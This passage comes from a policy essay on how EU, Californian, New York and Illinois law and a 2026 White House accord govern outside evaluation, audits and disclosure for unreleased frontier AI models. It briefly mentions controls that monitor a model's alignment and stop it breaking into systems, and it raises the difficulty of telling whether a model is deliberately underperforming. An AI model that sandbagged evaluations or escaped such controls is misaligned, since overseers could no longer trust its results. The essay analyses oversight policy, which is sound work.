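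The Act does require developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. It presumes that a model meets this threshold if training uses more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before the public does. Developers must evaluate such models, including by adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't itself require them to use outside evaluators.

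The Code of Practice fills that gap for companies that sign it. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a safety report by the time a model goes on the market. The report includes any available findings from independent evaluators, or a justification if there were none. It also describes the access and resources the evaluators received, or the evaluators can send that description to the AI Office themselves. The second route is useful because a developer that gave its testers only three days has a reason to describe the arrangement vaguely.

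The public gets less information than the regulator. Signatories publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU has the most complete rules for reporting the terms of outside testing to a regulator, but a partner deciding whether to use a model may never see that information. A developer that breaches the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

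### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model.

A commercial partner's early use therefore usually counts as deployment in California, whereas an evaluator's does not. Partners that both test a model and use it commercially are harder to classify. A software company might spend two weeks reporting faults to the developer while also building a product, and the two companies could honestly describe the purpose differently. Once the partner's customers are using the product, it is much harder to argue that the main purpose is evaluation.

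SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model, and the report can be part of a system card. OpenAI published a system card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June, which fits this reading of the law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. But a developer can comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved, and the law doesn't require it to hire an evaluator, name one or publish the terms.

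Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must explain the nature of the redaction and keep the original for five years, so an investigator can check it later. A company must pass employees' reports from its anonymous safety channel to its officers and directors at least quarterly. A developer that breaks the law or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

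Neither law would have given Bing's users in India much protection. They were outside California and the EU, and independent estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. If Microsoft ran the same test today on a current frontier model, SB 53 would probably require OpenAI to publish a report when it handed over the model, but it would not require either company to tell users that they were part of a test.

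New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably also requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, without requiring them to hire any, and probably also counts a partner's commercial use as deployment. The main difference is that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Faster reporting could help other partners using the same model, if the state passes on the warning.

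Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Because the audits are annual, the definition of deployment should matter less for them than for a report due at launch. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its own rules when it gave partners early access. But if a partner launched a faulty product in February, an audit the following winter would come too late to help its customers much.

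None of these laws sets a minimum period for outside testing before a partner gets a model. A developer could give an evaluator two days to test a model, report this accurately and give fifty companies access on the third day.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, although both sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and Microsoft launched the best-known product built on a model that was unreleased at the time.

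Duball calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after Trump's preferred term for AI. These are evidently the same document, since both accounts give the same six signatories, and the date and the four points also match in other reports. Anthropic was referring to this agreement when it mentioned a White House accord in October, as it brought in METR's evaluators.

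Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
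4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the issues.

The fourth point would close a gap by giving auditors a way to reach directors without going through the chief executive. The accord does less for everyone else because its four points, as Mascellino describes them, send findings to the board without requiring the company to publish them, and set no conditions for commercial partners.

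The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. (Stan names SpaceX where the September reports have xAI. Elon Musk runs both.)

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
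| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical controls it plans, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but it would hardly have time to choose one carefully. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline with just a signed contract. The last item commits the company only to "aim" for a meeting.

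The commitments remain voluntary. In October the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but the White House has announced no means of enforcing the commitments. However, the export restrictions in June showed that the government has some informal power over these companies.

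Opinions of the accord differ mainly on whether it is a first step or a substitute for law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies are accepting responsibility. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also told reporters that it was a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open.

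Desai (2026), who sells audits, makes the most specific criticism. *Schellman CEO* points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. It could also agree on a narrow scope with the auditor, and customers might then mistake a clean report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation.

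Schellman already provides accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements could bring it business and keep out competitors. Desai's description of the gap is still correct. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for similar rules on conflicts of interest, and many of its supporters are small research groups that might struggle with formal accreditation. Her remedy needs more caution, because an accountancy firm could satisfy a conventional accreditation scheme without knowing how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Desai partly accepts this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified for everything.

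Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, so they have an interest too. But this body could at least disqualify an auditor independently of the company paying for the audit. The accord as it stands would presumably let Anthropic count Accenture as an auditor, despite their large commercial partnership.

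The gap also existed in 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden White House security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments didn't detail who would do the auditing. The 2026 accord is better because it gives the board a role and the companies a date for hiring someone, but who counts as independent is still an open question.

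### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep some of this information private. A report on how a model evades DNA screening could help someone evade it. Details of training methods could help a competitor or a less careful developer. A list of the hospitals and power companies using a cyber model early would help attackers choose targets. A partner may also want to keep its next product secret for ordinary commercial reasons.

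Those reasons apply unevenly to the four disclosures. They are strongest for detailed findings, fairly strong for a description of a fix that attackers might get around, and weak for the terms of access. Learning that an evaluator had ten days with the filters off and that the developer could redact the report would probably not help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. The fact that outsiders had access may be commercially sensitive before launch, but much less so afterwards.

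Secrecy about who tested a model also makes the published results less informative. Suppose a model has a serious fault that each evaluator has a 40% chance of finding. If five evaluators test it independently, all five would miss the fault about 8% of the time, so five clean reports would be strong evidence against such a fault. Now suppose readers see only three clean reports. If only three evaluators tested the model, the reports are moderately reassuring, because all three would miss such a fault about 22% of the time. If five tested it and the developer suppressed the other two reports, those two may describe a serious fault. Readers can't distinguish these cases unless they know how many evaluators tested the model.

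Medicine partly addresses the same problem by having researchers register a clinical trial before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear. A developer could similarly give a regulator a list of everyone who receives an unreleased model, adding each name when access begins, and publish most of the list at release. It could leave out partners who would become targets if named, and publish the number of them instead. The list would take little work to keep, since the developer already has to know whose accounts to close.

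Developers may object that evaluators sometimes stop for ordinary reasons, such as a staff member falling ill, and that a missing report would look sinister. A sentence of explanation would usually resolve this, as it did when Apollo decided against a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. More seriously, developers might invite fewer evaluators if the public expected a report from each one. Rules that require some outside testing would limit that effect, but California's and New York's don't require any, so a register there could discourage the testing it was meant to reveal. The EU's Code is a better place to start because its signatories already have to justify using no independent evaluators.

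Partners need some information sooner than the public does. If an evaluator finds that a model stops refusing dangerous biology requests when its filters are off, the developer should tell every partner with the filters off that day. A contract can require the developer to report serious findings within a fixed number of hours, in enough detail for the partner to protect its users. It can also require the partner to keep the findings private until the problem is fixed. The partner should have the same duty to report serious findings to the developer, since its customers may find a problem first.

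The most useful disclosure for people in a trial is also the easiest to make. The developer could put a line above the chat box explaining that the model is unreleased, that it may behave strangely, and where to report it if it does. This would reveal nothing about how the developer built the model, and it could have helped Microsoft's support staff understand what Deepa Gupta was complaining about.
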